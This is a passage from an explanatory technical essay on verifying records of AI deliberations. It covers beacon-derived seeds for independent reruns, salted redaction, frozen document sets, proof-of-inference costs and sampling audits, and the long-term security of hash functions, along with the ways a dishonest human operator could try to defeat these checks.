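Control over the weights may be more practical than control over chips. If the only copy of a model is on attested servers in a court's building, and those servers log every start, nobody can run it secretly. This works only if the operator has never had its own copy, so the operator can't be the company that trained the model. It also conflicts with the case for open weights, which is that anyone can replay a record made with an open model. The same access lets anyone rehearse with the model without leaving a record.

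### Withholding text openly

An operator sometimes has a good reason to leave something out. Suppose a search result in entry 733 names a private individual. If the operator deletes the entry, the log's proofs fail, and if it publishes the entry, it harms that person. With a salted digest, the operator can remove the name and leave a visible gap:

1. When the software logs an entry, it draws a fresh random string, called a *salt*, for each field.
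2. It joins the salt to the field's text and hashes them together. It then builds the entry's digest from these salted digests.
3. To withhold a field, the operator publishes its salted digest in place of the text and keeps the salt secret.
4. Readers compute the same digest for the entry as before, so its inclusion proof still works.
5. If a dispute arises, the operator gives the text and the salt to an auditor, who hashes them and compares the result with the published digest.

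The salt does the same job as the random string in a commitment. Emirdag's format has no salt. It keeps the name of the removed field, the policy that justified the removal, the time, and a plain SHA-256 digest of the original text, so someone could recover a removed name by hashing a list of a million names and looking for a match. The operator has to salt every field from the start, because nobody can add a salt to an entry already in the log.

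Readers can see how many fields are missing and where, but can't tell whether a missing field held a private name or an embarrassing argument. An auditor should therefore examine the withheld text, or a random sample if there is a lot of it. Redaction also blocks other checks. If 40 later entries drew on redacted text in entry 733, outsiders can't replay any of them.

Limiting how much text the operator can withhold would discourage abuse. If the operator redacts the conclusion of a declared run, readers should count that run as missing.

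## Can claimed independent reruns be shown to have run separately?

Suppose the operator declares 20 reruns in advance, publishes all 20, and every one reaches conclusion C. The agreement is strong evidence about the model only if the reruns were separate. "Separate" can mean four things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | How an operator could falsify it | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty distinct computations took place | Run the model once and publish reworded copies | A replay or proof of every output, each with a different seed |
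| No run saw another's output | Let run 7 find a draft of run 3 through a search | A log of everything each run read, or a frozen set of documents |
| Nobody chose the seeds | Try 67 seeds and declare the best 20 | Seeds based on a random value published after the declaration |
| Different parties ran them | Act under several names | Knowledge of who the parties are |

Readers mostly need the first three. If they can establish those, it matters much less whose machines did the work.

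### Seeds from a public beacon

A public randomness beacon publishes random values that nobody could predict or choose. The League of Entropy, a group of organisations, runs one called drand, which publishes a value every three seconds on its fastest network. The members produce each value jointly. If enough of them colluded, they could learn a value early, but they couldn't change it, because each round has only one valid value.

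Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, use the drand beacon for a similar problem. The owner of a private dataset wants to show outsiders a random sample, but the outsiders suspect the owner will pick the best items. The owner therefore commits to every item first and registers the commitment with several independent servers. The beacon value published two rounds later determines which items the owner must reveal. The servers reject any commitment that arrives less than a second before that value is due. The outsiders have to trust the beacon and at least one server, but not the owner.

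An operator could do the same with reruns. It would log the digest of the weights W, the starting prompt x, the sampling settings, the number of runs n, and the number of a future beacon round. When that round's value B appears, the seed for run i is

sᵢ = H(B ‖ i)

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data.

The operator should choose a round at least a day ahead. Karamuk and colleagues used a gap of a few seconds and deliberately delayed many of their test submissions. The servers accepted only 807 of 1,890. A day's notice would make a slow connection harmless and give the log's witnesses plenty of time to countersign the declaration.

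The toy hash function from the Merkle tree example, which calculates 3L + 7R and keeps the last two digits, can illustrate this. If L is a beacon value of 46 and R is the run number, run 1 gets 3 × 46 + 7 × 1 = 145, or seed 45. Runs 2 and 3 get seeds 52 and 59. If each run writes a single word and the software divides the seed by 100 to get its random draw, the draws are 0.45, 0.52 and 0.59. With the earlier probabilities of 0.5 for "just", 0.3 for "unjust" and 0.2 for "unclear", the three runs write "just", "unjust" and "unjust".

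An operator who wanted three "justs" is stuck. It can't change the 46, and if it copies run 1's word into run 2, anyone can calculate that seed 52 gives "unjust". (The toy seeds are suspiciously close together. SHA-256 would give seeds with no visible relation to one another.)

### Why one machine is enough

Let F be the function that turns the weights, the prompt and a seed into a text. The argument has three steps:

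1. The operator fixed W, x and n before anyone could know B, so it could not have picked them to suit particular seeds.
2. Once B is public, it determines all n seeds.
3. F gives exactly one text for each seed, and a replay or a proof of inference shows that output i equals F(W, x, sᵢ) for every i from 1 to n.

The operator therefore could not choose any of the outputs. Output 7 is the text that an isolated computer would have produced from seed 7, even if the operator ran all 20 reruns on one GPU and its staff read the results of run 3 while the reruns were under way. The operator can't submit run 3's text as run 7, because it doesn't match seed 7, or substitute a better run from a secret batch, because that run's seed isn't on the list.

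The seeds also behave like independent random numbers. If the model reaches C with probability p, the chance that all n reruns reach C is pⁿ, as it would be for reruns on n separate machines. So a reader can treat 20 agreements out of 20 as 20 independent draws from this model with this prompt.

The outputs also support the claim that 20 distinct computations took place. Song explains that a proof shows the operator holds a valid record of the computation, but not which GPU did the work. Producing such a record afterwards takes at least as much computation as running the model honestly, so someone must have done the work for each of the 20 seeds. The operator may save a little computation by processing the shared starting prompt once for all 20, which is harmless because every run needs the same numbers from it.

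The argument fails if F can give more than one text for the same seed, a problem that Thinking Machines Lab traced to batching. An operator could then run seed 7 many times under different server loads and keep the version it liked best. All the versions would probably pass Karvonen and colleagues' DiFR check, because DiFR allows for small differences in arithmetic. If rounding could tip the choice between two tokens at ten points in each version, the operator could have up to 1,024 versions to choose from. For important reruns, the operator should use software whose output repeats exactly.

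### Which methods check the seed

With greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely next token, so every rerun of a prompt should produce the same reply. The operator could publish 20 valid proofs, and readers would learn no more than they would from one. Solberg notes that a server can store the proof of a greedy reply and send it again when someone repeats the prompt. This is harmless to a customer who wants the model's answer, but it would mislead readers if the proofs were presented as independent reruns.

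FlashProve's default setting therefore can't help with reruns of a single prompt. Its looser optional setting doesn't check the seed, so an operator could generate many replies, choose one it liked and attach a valid proof.

Sable does check the seed, which it derives partly from an outside number. It hashes the seed with each token's position to get that token's random draw. For run i, the operator would use H(B ‖ i) as the outside number, so a proof for run 7 would fail if the operator had used anything other than H(B ‖ 7).

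Song's system also checks the sampling rule, but only for a random selection of tokens. Its random draws depend partly on a number the operator supplies, and Song says the system doesn't protect against an operator who keeps trying new numbers. To prevent this, that number would also have to come from the beacon.

With seeds from a beacon, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Does it tie the text to the seed? | What the operator can still choose |
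|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, default setting | No | Nothing, but all reruns of a prompt are identical |
| FlashProve, optional setting | No | Any text that meets the looser standard |
| Sable | Yes, for every token | Nothing |
| Song | Yes, for a sample of tokens | Just under half of the tokens |
| Exact replay | Yes, for every token | Nothing |
| DiFR | Yes, allowing for rounding | Which way some near-ties fall |

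Rinberg and colleagues point out that an operator who can choose the seeds can use them to steer a model's output while every token still looks normal. The operator doesn't need to tamper with any text, and a test of whether the model was likely to write the text would not detect this.

### Starting again after a bad draw

The operator can compute all 20 outputs as soon as the beacon value appears, before readers have seen anything. If it dislikes the result, it could blame a crash and declare a new set of reruns for a later beacon round.

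Karamuk and colleagues calculated how much secret retries would help a dataset owner who has to reveal a random sample. If ten of 1,000 items are flawed and the owner has to reveal 100, a single sample misses all ten flawed items 35% of the time. An owner who secretly draws five samples gets at least one with no flawed items 88% of the time.

Starting again is most useful to an operator whose model already strongly favours C. If the model reaches C in 90% of runs, a set of 20 runs is unanimous 12% of the time, and at least one of five sets is unanimous 48% of the time. If it reaches C in 60% of runs, making five sets only raises the chance of a unanimous one from 1 in 27,000 to about 1 in 5,500.

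Karamuk and colleagues propose giving each audit a name and having the servers accept only one commitment under that name. Afterwards, the reader asks the servers what the owner registered instead of relying on what the owner chooses to show. If a commitment exists and the owner can't complete it, the audit fails, so an honest owner can fail because one server broke down.

A parliament could apply the same rule to a deliberation by announcing the name, such as "income transfer, March", and accepting only the first declaration under it. It would also have to specify whose signing key counts. Anyone can create as many signing keys as they like, so an operator that could pick its own name and key could register 50 declarations and show the parliament the best one.

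The same trick works on single replies. Solberg warns that a server could refuse requests until a customer sends a number that produces a favorable seed, and suggests that customers count the refusals or withhold the number until the server has committed to answering. Rinberg and colleagues also recommend limiting the number of retries and letting auditors check them.

In one of their stricter proposals, a separate trusted system keeps a secret key and supplies the randomness a little at a time, depending on the text so far, so the operator cannot look ahead. In a deliberation, a court could run this system and record every request, so an abandoned run would leave a trace. Supplying randomness once per output, at 0.2 seconds each time, would add at most about 29 hours to a run with 524,000 outputs. The court would commit to the key beforehand and publish it at the end so readers could recompute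 the seeds.

### Choosing the prompt

A beacon does not protect against an operator who tried many wordings of the question before the declaration. The reruns would then be a fair sample of the model's answers to a slanted question.

Readers can reduce this risk by using the beacon to select the wordings too. Suppose the operator and its critics together write 200 versions of the question and log them all. The beacon value then selects 20, one for each rerun, and output i has to equal F(W, xᵢ, sᵢ), where xᵢ is the wording for run i. If ten of the versions the operator adds are slanted, on average only one of the 20 reruns will use a slanted version.

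The pool still has to be fair. Karamuk and colleagues caution that a random sample shows the quality of the set it came from, but not whether the owner left anything out. Critics should therefore be able to add wordings until the pool closes, and both sides should agree on how many each may add.

Greedy reruns are also useful if the prompt is worded differently each time, since each wording can lead to a different text. These reruns would test whether the conclusion holds when the wording changes, but not how often chance would change it.

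### When one run's output reaches another

The argument so far assumes that the model reads only the prompt and its own text. In the example deliberation, agents also use a search tool, so the output of run i depends on its tool results Tᵢ:

yᵢ = F(W, x, sᵢ, Tᵢ)

Suppose run 3 finishes first and the operator posts its draft online. Agent 3 in run 7 then searches for objections to the income transfer, finds that draft and adopts its main argument. The two runs are no longer separate, but every entry in run 7 would still pass a check by replay or proof, because the model did write that text after reading that search result.

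Runs can also influence each other through a shared memory file, a note that an agent leaves on a public website, or a stored reply. Song lists answering a request with a stored reply to a similar one as one realistic way for a provider to save money. If two reruns asked a second model to summarise the evidence, the later rerun might receive the summary written for the earlier one.

A full log helps readers find such leaks because they can search each run's tool results for passages from the other 19. They would probably find a copied draft, but they could easily miss a paraphrase. A dishonest search provider could also plant one run's arguments in another's results without quoting anything.

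Freezing the evidence is a stronger defence. Before the beacon round, the operator saves a copy of every document that the tools may use and logs the digest of the collection, D. The search tool runs on that collection with fixed software, so the same query always returns the same result. The output is then

yᵢ = F(W, x, D, sᵢ)

and the argument from the three steps works again. Nothing in the collection can contain the output of a rerun, because when the operator froze it, nobody knew the seeds and so nobody could have computed those outputs. The collection could contain the main run if the operator had already published it. To prevent this, the operator could freeze the collection before the main run starts and take the main run's seed from the same beacon value, as run 0.

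Each rerun still searches the frozen collection separately, so one may find evidence that another misses. But the collection can be out of date, and if someone plants a false document there, all 20 reruns can find it. Critics should have time to inspect the collection and add to it. The agents also need to start each run with an empty memory and be unable to write anywhere another run can read.

Timing can also change the result, though this is less obvious. In the example, ten agents work at once, and each reads whichever drafts have arrived. If the operator pauses agent 2 for a minute, agent 3 writes its objection without having seen agent 2's case for the transfer, and the rest of the run may go differently. F therefore no longer gives a single result for the same weights, seeds and documents. Ten agents can finish in 3,628,800 different orders, so an operator could try different pauses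 much as it might try different seeds.

The operator can remove this freedom by dividing the deliberation into rounds. In each round, every agent reads the previous round's drafts in a fixed order, and no agent sees a new draft until all ten have finished, so the agents' relative speed doesn't affect what they read. Each output also needs its own seed, such as H(B ‖ i ‖ k) for output k of run i. The operator should publish the program that passes drafts between agents. Readers can run it on the recorded outputs, without a GPU, to check that it gives each agent the recorded input.

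### Reruns by several operators

Suppose a university, a newspaper and a rival AI company each agree to do one rerun. The last to finish could save money by copying another's result, or adjust its own after seeing theirs. *VeriLLM* (2025) argues that systems relying on several parties to repeat the same work "collapse under rational laziness", because a party that expects the others to do the work properly has little reason to do it again.

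*Commit-then-reveal* prevents each party from seeing the others' results before it has fixed its own:

1. Each operator finishes its run and draws a secret random string r. If its output is y, it publishes the commitment H(name ‖ r ‖ y).
2. The log accepts commitments until a deadline.
3. After the deadline, every operator publishes its r and y, and readers recompute the digests.

The operator's name has to be part of the hashed data. If the university published only H(r ‖ y), the newspaper could publish the same digest as its own commitment without knowing r or y. When the university revealed r and y, the newspaper could reveal the same values, and both commitments would pass verification. Signing the digest wouldn't help, because the newspaper could sign the copied digest itself. If the hashed data includes the name, the copied digest matches only if the newspaper reveals the name "university",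 and readers would reject the newspaper's commitment.

An operator can still refuse to reveal its output after seeing the others'. Readers could count the refusal as a disagreement, as they would with any missing run. Or the operators could encrypt their outputs so that a later drand value unlocks them. Anyone could then open them on the chosen date without the operators' help.

The scheme fails if operators collude. The university could privately send its output to the newspaper before the deadline, and the newspaper could commit to that output under its own name with its own random string. Both commitments would be valid, and nothing in the log would show that the newspaper never ran the model.

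Beacon seeds make this kind of copying detectable. If each operator's seed is H(B ‖ name), the university's text won't match the newspaper's seed, and a replay or proof will show the mismatch. Including the name also keeps honest operators who use the same prompt from sharing a seed and only replaying the same run. Commit-then-reveal is most useful when readers can't check outputs against seeds, for example with a closed model that comes without proofs.

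No cryptographic test can show that the operators are different parties. One company could create 20 signing keys and claim they belong to 20 institutions. Karamuk and colleagues leave this check to the people who run their system, and plan to admit one invited participant per institution. Even real institutions may share a funder or rent servers from the same company. A sceptical reader should find out who owns and funds the institutions, and should give more weight to a rerun by an operator who would have preferred the opposite conclusion.

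### Copies, chips and shared passages

Some other kinds of evidence might seem to show that runs were separate, but they are weaker.

Filecoin, a network that pays people to store files, uses *proofs of replication*. If a customer pays for 20 copies of a file, a dishonest provider might keep one and claim to have 20. Filecoin therefore requires the provider to encode each copy differently, using a process that takes hours for a large block of data. The provider must later produce randomly chosen pieces of each encoded copy, with a deadline too short to encode the file again, so a provider that kept only one copy would fail.

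Proofs of replication can provide good evidence that an operator stores 20 separate copies of a model's weights. But the operator could store all 20 and run the model from only one of them, or not run it at all, so the proofs are almost no evidence of separate runs.

Attested chips give more relevant evidence. Each chip signs with its own key, so 20 runs signed with 20 different keys indicate that 20 chips took part, unless someone has extracted the keys. But the chips could have exchanged drafts over a network, and a single chip can do 20 separate reruns if its software keeps them apart, so the number of chips matters less than what the attested program does. If the program's published code takes the seed from the beacon, clears the memory before each run and allows no connection except to the log and the frozen documents, the attestation supports the claim that no run saw another's output.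 This could be the best available evidence for a closed model, though an operator who can forge attestations could fake this evidence too.

Finally, readers can look for long passages that appear in more than one run. The randomness in a token can be measured in bits. A token to which the model gives a probability of one half carries one bit, and a token that is certain carries none. The 61% average that Karvonen and colleagues recorded for Llama 3.1 8B is about 0.7 bits per token. At a more cautious 0.5 bits, the chance that a second run writes the same 1,000 tokens is

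2^(−0.5 × 1,000) = 2⁻⁵⁰⁰

or about 3 in 10¹⁵¹.

A match could occur at many places in a long record. Twenty runs make 190 pairs, and if each run is a billion tokens long, each pair has 10¹⁸ combinations of starting points, which gives about 2⁶⁷ chances. The probability of an accidental match is still only about 2⁻⁴³³. Even a match of 175 tokens would occur by accident less than once in a million such sets of runs.

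A match may still have an innocent explanation, such as both runs quoting the same search result or the model having memorized a famous speech. The calculation wouldn't apply to such passages because their tokens are chosen with almost no randomness. Readers should first remove quotations, then use the model's weights to calculate how likely each remaining token in the matching passage was. If the match is still extremely improbable, the runs almost certainly shared a text or a seed.

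Finding no shared passages is much weaker evidence, because an operator could have a model rewrite one run 20 times in different words, or give every run a summary of the first. Readers can rule out rewriting by checking each output against its seed, and can look for the summary in each run's recorded inputs.

Even reruns that pass every one of these checks can all make the same mistake, because the same model wrote them.

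## How much checking a record of billions of tokens needs

The checks described so far cover one entry or one run at a time, but a large AI project can produce millions of entries. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. The imaginary deliberation has about a billion tokens in its main run and would have 21 billion with 20 reruns of the same length, so six billion is a realistic size for a serious deliberation.

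### A budget for six billion tokens

The published speeds of FlashProve and Sable give a rough idea of how much computation it would take to prove everything. According to Pogorelec, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU. Six billion tokens would therefore take about 630 GPU-days, or just over six days on 100 GPUs. The operator would produce 5.9 million proofs, each covering 1,024 tokens and together filling about 110 terabytes.

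A machine with 24 processor threads checks a FlashProve proof in 17 seconds, so checking all the proofs one after another would take about three years. But a single thread can check a proof in 21 seconds, so if the machine had enough memory to check 24 at once, it would finish in about 59 days.

Solberg puts the price of a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, or about $94,000 for six billion tokens. Proving four texts together lowers the price to 4.4 cents per text, or about $64,000 in total. The grouped proofs would fill about 92 terabytes, and 24 processor cores could check them in about five days.

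Those sums are small for a deliberation that a parliament intends to act on, but the real cost could be far higher. The six billion tokens include only what the agents wrote, and a proof also has to cover what they read. If an agent reads 50,000 tokens before writing 1,000, the operator has to prove 51 times as many tokens as the agent wrote. Even at Sable's price for short texts, that would cost about $4.8 million. Long texts also cost more per token, and Solberg's GPU ran out of memory on a text of 32,768 tokens.

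Anthropic's agents used an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, while the FlashProve figures are for Llama 4 Maverick and the Sable figures are for Qwen2.5-32B. Nobody has published such figures for the model that wrote the Fermat proof.

By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, so the budget of 630 GPU-days would check 5.9 million of the six billion tokens. Checking every token this way would take about 1,800 GPU-years and produce 113 petabytes of proofs.

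### What random checks can find

An operator or auditor who can't afford to check everything can check a random sample. Suppose that 10% of the outputs are bad, meaning that the named model did not produce them from the recorded input and seed. One random check misses the problem 90% of the time, two checks both miss it 81% of the time, and 44 checks all miss it less than 1% of the time. In general, if a fraction s of the outputs is bad, the chance that k random checks catch at least one is

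1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

| Fraction of outputs that are bad | Checks for a 99% chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the record. The same 459 checks will find a fault affecting 1% of a record, whether it has one billion tokens or six billion. At Solberg's price of 28 cents per proof for a text of 16,384 tokens, 459 proofs would cost about $129.

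If the operator has changed only one entry, the change is much harder to find. When the checker never picks the same entry twice, k checks find a single bad entry among N with probability k/N. For the 1,048,576 entries in the example, 459 checks would find it about once in 2,300 attempts. A 99% chance of finding it would take 1,038,091 checks, which is almost the whole record.

Sampling is therefore good at catching an operator who substitutes a cheaper model to save money, because the savings are small unless the operator does it often, but it is poor at catching one who wants a different conclusion. Suppose staff rewrite entry 500 so that agent 3 withdraws its objection to the income transfer, and the other agents respond honestly to the rewritten version. The whole deliberation may change direction, but only entry 500 would fail a check, because the named model did produce every later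 output.

Many readers who sample separately are much more likely to catch a false proof than one reader is. If the operator publishes 1.46 million Sable proofs and 10,000 readers each check 459 of them at random, there is a 96% chance that somebody checks any particular proof. Each reader would have to download about 65 gigabytes and run one processor core for about two and a half hours. A reader who finds a false proof can send it to everyone else, who can confirm the failure for themselves. But only a very controversial deliberation is likely to attract that many volunteers.

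### Choosing the sample after the operator commits

If the operator knew in advance which 459 outputs an auditor would check, it could use the named model for those and a cheaper one for all the others. The sample must therefore stay unpredictable until the operator can no longer change the record:

1. The operator logs every entry, and witnesses countersign the tree head.
2. A public randomness beacon publishes a value B, in a round that everyone agreed on beforehand.
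3. Readers compute H(B ‖ 1), H(B ‖ 2) and so on, and turn each digest into an entry number by dividing it by the number of entries and taking the remainder.
4. The operator proves the chosen outputs, or lets an auditor replay them, before a deadline. Readers count a missing answer as a failure.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design for checking how others use AI chips. The inspected party first hands over signed digests of its data but keeps the data. The inspector later asks for a randomly chosen part of the data to be submitted for recomputation. The design relies on recomputation for now and would replace it with zero-knowledge proofs once those become practical.

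Without a beacon, the operator might choose the sample by hashing its own tree head. It could then keep making a harmless change, such as adding a different random string to one entry, and rehashing until the sample missed every bad output. If 1% of the outputs are bad, a sample of 459 misses them all about once in 101 attempts. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, tested a similar attack on their own system with GPT-2, and each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop. At that speed, 101 attempts take just over a second, so the sample's nominal 99% chance of including a bad output doesn't hold against an operator who does this.

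More checks can make up for repeated attempts. If the operator can make Q attempts, its chance of finding at least one clean sample is no more than

Q × (1 − s)ᵏ

If 1% of the outputs are bad, readers would need 1,833 checks instead of 459 to keep this chance below 1% against a million attempts. Song, whose FlashProve-Next also relies on sampling, allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and wants a failure rate below about one in a trillion. Meeting that standard would take about 7,200 checks when 1% of the outputs are bad.

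A beacon removes the need for these extra checks only if the operator can submit just one record. Lim and Yong warn that an operator could register many versions before the beacon value appears, then use the one that does best under the sampling. The rule suggested earlier for reruns would also prevent this, because a parliament would accept only the first declaration under a given name.

### Sampling inside a calculation

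Some systems save more by proving only part of the calculation behind each output. Lim and Yong divide the calculation into chunks, roughly two for each layer of the model. The operator commits to the numbers that pass between chunks and then proves a random selection of the chunks. It also always proves the first and last chunks, which tie the calculation to the prompt and the answer.

For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving seven of the 47 chunks took 277 seconds, compared with 1,256 seconds for all 47. Lim and Yong also ran Llama-2-70B, which has 163 chunks, and proved the first and last chunks and three random ones. The proof was 4.34 mebibytes, and checking it took 46 seconds and didn't require the model's weights.

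Checking three random chunks out of 161 would catch a single false chunk only 1.9% of the time. Lim and Yong calculate that it would take 37 separate audits of the same fault to have a 50% chance of catching it, and 160 to have a 95% chance. In principle, one false chunk could change an answer. A forger could run the model honestly almost to the end, substitute internal numbers that lead to "no" instead of "yes", and calculate the last step correctly from those.

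When an auditor samples outputs and then samples chunks within them, the chance of checking a particular false chunk is the chance of picking its output multiplied by the chance of picking that chunk within it. Suppose 1% of the outputs each contain one false chunk. Checking every chunk in 459 random outputs gives a 99% chance of finding a fault, but checking only three random chunks in each gives an 8% chance. Getting back to 99% at three chunks per output would take about 24,700 outputs. Substituting a different model would probably make nearly every chunk false, though, so even this light check should catch ordinary substitution.

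The 70-billion-parameter test is also far from practical. The integer version of the model took 13.5 hours to run and had room for only eight tokens. Lim and Yong report these limits plainly, although they work for TrueOpen, which plans to use the protocol in a commercial network.

Song's default settings tolerate skipped computation as well as bad tokens, up to just under half of each in every reply. Stricter settings need more samples:

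| Bad fraction at which the guarantee begins | Random samples | Proving cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

By the same calculation, a threshold of 1% would need about 21,700 samples. Song defends the default by arguing that realistic ways of saving money affect most of a reply. For example, sending a request to a cheaper model makes all the computation bad. This argument is good for a commercial service but weak for a deliberation.

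Song also describes a cheat that the system may miss, in which the operator sets the internal numbers for most of the prompt to zero partway through the model. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of reading the prompt, while only about 4% of the computation would count as bad. Nobody has measured how it would affect the replies, but an agent treated this way might largely ignore the arguments it was supposed to answer.

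Song's proofs are still slow, even with sampling. With 153 samples, a proof for a model of 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. Sable takes about a fifth of that time for 4,096 tokens from a model more than 50 times as large, without sampling, but it does not hide the weights.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives up more certainty for much greater speed. The operator commits to the intermediate numbers of the calculation in a Merkle tree, then reveals a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. For Llama-2-7B, committing to the numbers took 5.8 milliseconds and opening each one took a fraction of a millisecond. The older proof system zkLLM took 388 seconds for the same model. The faster method produces a larger file, about 1.7 megabytes instead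 of 183 kilobytes.

The method assumes that models which behave differently also have clearly different internal numbers. Anchuri and colleagues found this true of the models they tested, and several attempts to fake the numbers failed. They recommend the method where a checker can test the same provider many times and penalise any cheating it finds. That suits an operator running millions of entries through one model, but works much less well for a single decisive entry, because a forger needs to succeed only once.

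### Outside checkers who reread the text

*VeriLLM* assigns the checking to a network of outside computers that hold the model's weights. They feed each finished text through the model in one pass, as DiFR does, and compare the internal numbers with those that the original computer committed to, allowing for rounding. *VeriLLM* randomly selects which computers do the checking and which numbers they must submit. Writing a new text and checking an old one look like the same job to the computer that receives it, so it can't be set to do one kind less carefully. If a result is disputed, a new group of checkers repeats the work.

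The paper estimates that checking takes about 1% as much compute as generating the text, which would make it practical to check everything. This figure is misleading for long deliberations. The estimate divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and the reply, so the 1% applies when the prompt is a hundredth of the text. For an agent that reads 50,000 tokens and writes 1,000, the same formula gives 98%, because most of the original work was reading and the checker has to repeat it.

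The method also requires most of the network's checkers to be honest. Having a referee settle a dispute between two replays requires only one side to be honest, which is a safer assumption for a deliberation with determined critics. If the network's checkers compare only internal numbers, an edited text could pass the check, as with TOPLOC.

### Replaying a sample and proving the decisive steps

A more economical plan for the six-billion-token record is to log everything, replay a random sample and prove the steps that matter most. At 1,000 tokens each, the record has six million outputs. Crosby and Wallach's prototype could log them in about an hour, and replaying 459 of them would repeat less than a hundredth of one percent of the original work. The operator would then prove, say, 1,000 outputs chosen for their importance:

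| Plan | Extra cost | Chance of detection if 1% of outputs are bad | Chance of detection if one output is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | About an hour of computing | None if the change came before logging | None if the change came before logging |
| Log everything and replay 459 outputs | 459 replays | 99% | About 1 in 13,000 |
| Log everything, replay 459 and prove 1,000 chosen outputs | 459 replays and about $280 | At least 99% | Near certainty if it is one of the 1,000 |
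| Prove every output with Sable | $94,000, or millions with long prompts | Near certainty | Near certainty |

The $280 assumes that each of the 1,000 proofs covers 16,384 tokens. The plan is good value, but whether it catches a single change depends on who chooses the 1,000 outputs. If the operator chooses them, it will leave out the one it altered. Critics should choose them after the operator has committed to the record. They can look for places where an agent suddenly changed position or an objection disappeared, and a rewritten entry 500 would be an obvious candidate.

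Following the parent links back from the conclusion narrows down which entries to check only for the first few steps. If each output depends on five earlier ones and none of them overlap, there are almost two million entries nine steps back. Critics will have to judge which ones made a difference, and a skilful forger might falsify an early entry that looks unimportant.

The conclusion may depend on too much input to prove. If the coordinator reads 212 entries before writing it, the input is over 200,000 tokens, far beyond the 16,384 Solberg tested. The operator could have the coordinator combine the entries in stages, about a dozen at a time, so each stage is short enough for a proof. Alternatively, several outsiders could replay the conclusion exactly.

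If the weights are open, critics could also divide the complete replay among themselves. The record contains the input to every output, so each output can be replayed without waiting for earlier ones. Twenty universities could each take 300,000 outputs, and together they would catch even a single altered one, provided the university that received it did the work honestly. With long prompts, the complete replay would take about as much computing as the original deliberation, but each university would do only a twentieth of it.

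When an operator needs to keep a model's weights secret, FlashProve's limit of one token per proof is less of a problem if the decisive step is a one-word verdict. The operator could give the model a summary of the arguments in fewer than 1,024 tokens, have it answer "yes" or "no" with greedy decoding, and verify that answer with a single proof. Readers would still need another way to check how the model wrote the summary.

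## Will the evidence still hold in later decades?

If a parliament adopts the income transfer in 2026 because of the deliberation, people still paying for it in 2070 may want to reopen the question and examine the record. By then the operator may no longer exist, nobody will make the chips it used, and AI systems may be the best code-breakers. Whoever controls those systems may have a reason to forge a different record.

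### Two ways to match a digest

A forger who wants to swap one text for another without changing the published digest needs two texts with the same digest. The match is called a *collision* if the forger writes both texts, and a *second preimage* if the digest is already public and the forger has to find a different text that fits it.

Collisions are much easier to find than second preimages, because any two texts with the same digest count. Suppose digests have only two digits, as in the toy hash function. Matching one particular digest takes about 100 attempts on average. But 13 texts form 78 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair matches is about 56%. For a good hash function with n-bit digests, finding a second preimage takes about 2ⁿ attempts, while finding a collision takes only about 2^(n/2).

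An operator could use a collision to replace an entry after logging it. Before publication, it writes two versions of entry 500, one in which agent 3 objects to the transfer and one in which agent 3 withdraws the objection. Each version has 128 places where either of two wordings works, such as "but" or "however", so each has 2¹²⁸ variants. With that many, some variant of the first version probably has the same digest as some variant of the second. The operator logs the matching variant with the objection and can later substitute the one with the withdrawal. The root stays the same, so neither witnesses nor readers who compare tree heads would detect the change.

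Someone who takes over the archive in 2070 can't choose both entries in a colliding pair, because the original already exists. They need a second preimage, which is a different entry with the same digest. If they are willing to replace any one of the 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the work for SHA-256 falls from 2²⁵⁶ attempts to 2²³⁶.

The last column below assumes 10²¹ attempts a second, roughly the combined speed of the world's Bitcoin mining machines in 2025:

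| Attack | Attempts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 collision, best attack known by 2006 | 2⁶³ | 0.01 seconds |
| SHA-1 collision by trial and error | 2⁸⁰ | 20 minutes |
| SHA-256 collision | 2¹²⁸ | 11 billion years |
| SHA-1 second preimage | 2¹⁶⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁹ years |
| SHA-256 second preimage | 2²⁵⁶ | 4 × 10⁴⁸ years |

In theory, a large quantum computer could find a SHA-256 second preimage in about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still far out of reach.

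### How SHA-1 lost one protection

SHA-1 was the usual hash function before SHA-256. In 2005 the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang announced a way to find SHA-1 collisions faster than by trial and error. NIST (2006), the US agency that sets cryptographic standards, estimated that the attack would take 2⁶³ operations, 131,072 times fewer than the ideal 2⁸⁰. It accepted the attack as practical, although nobody had yet carried it out. Researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch institute, produced the first collision in 2017, two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. By 2020 other researchers could make two texts collide even when the texts began differently, which is closer to what an operator with two versions of entry 500 would need.

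Nobody has published a second preimage for SHA-1, so if a newspaper printed a record's SHA-1 digest in 2000, that digest still protects the record against later forgers. It probably also protects against the original operator, who would have needed a collision attack five years before anyone announced one. Archives had 12 years between that first warning in 2005 and the first collision in 2017, and they have had even longer to prepare for a second preimage. But SHA-1 is only one case, and SHA-256 might fail faster.

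### Code-breaking by AI in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate to become a US standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from a non-specialist researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. The attack reduces the work needed to recover a key from the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the old level of security but remove much of HAWK's appeal. The designers withdrew HAWK, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026).

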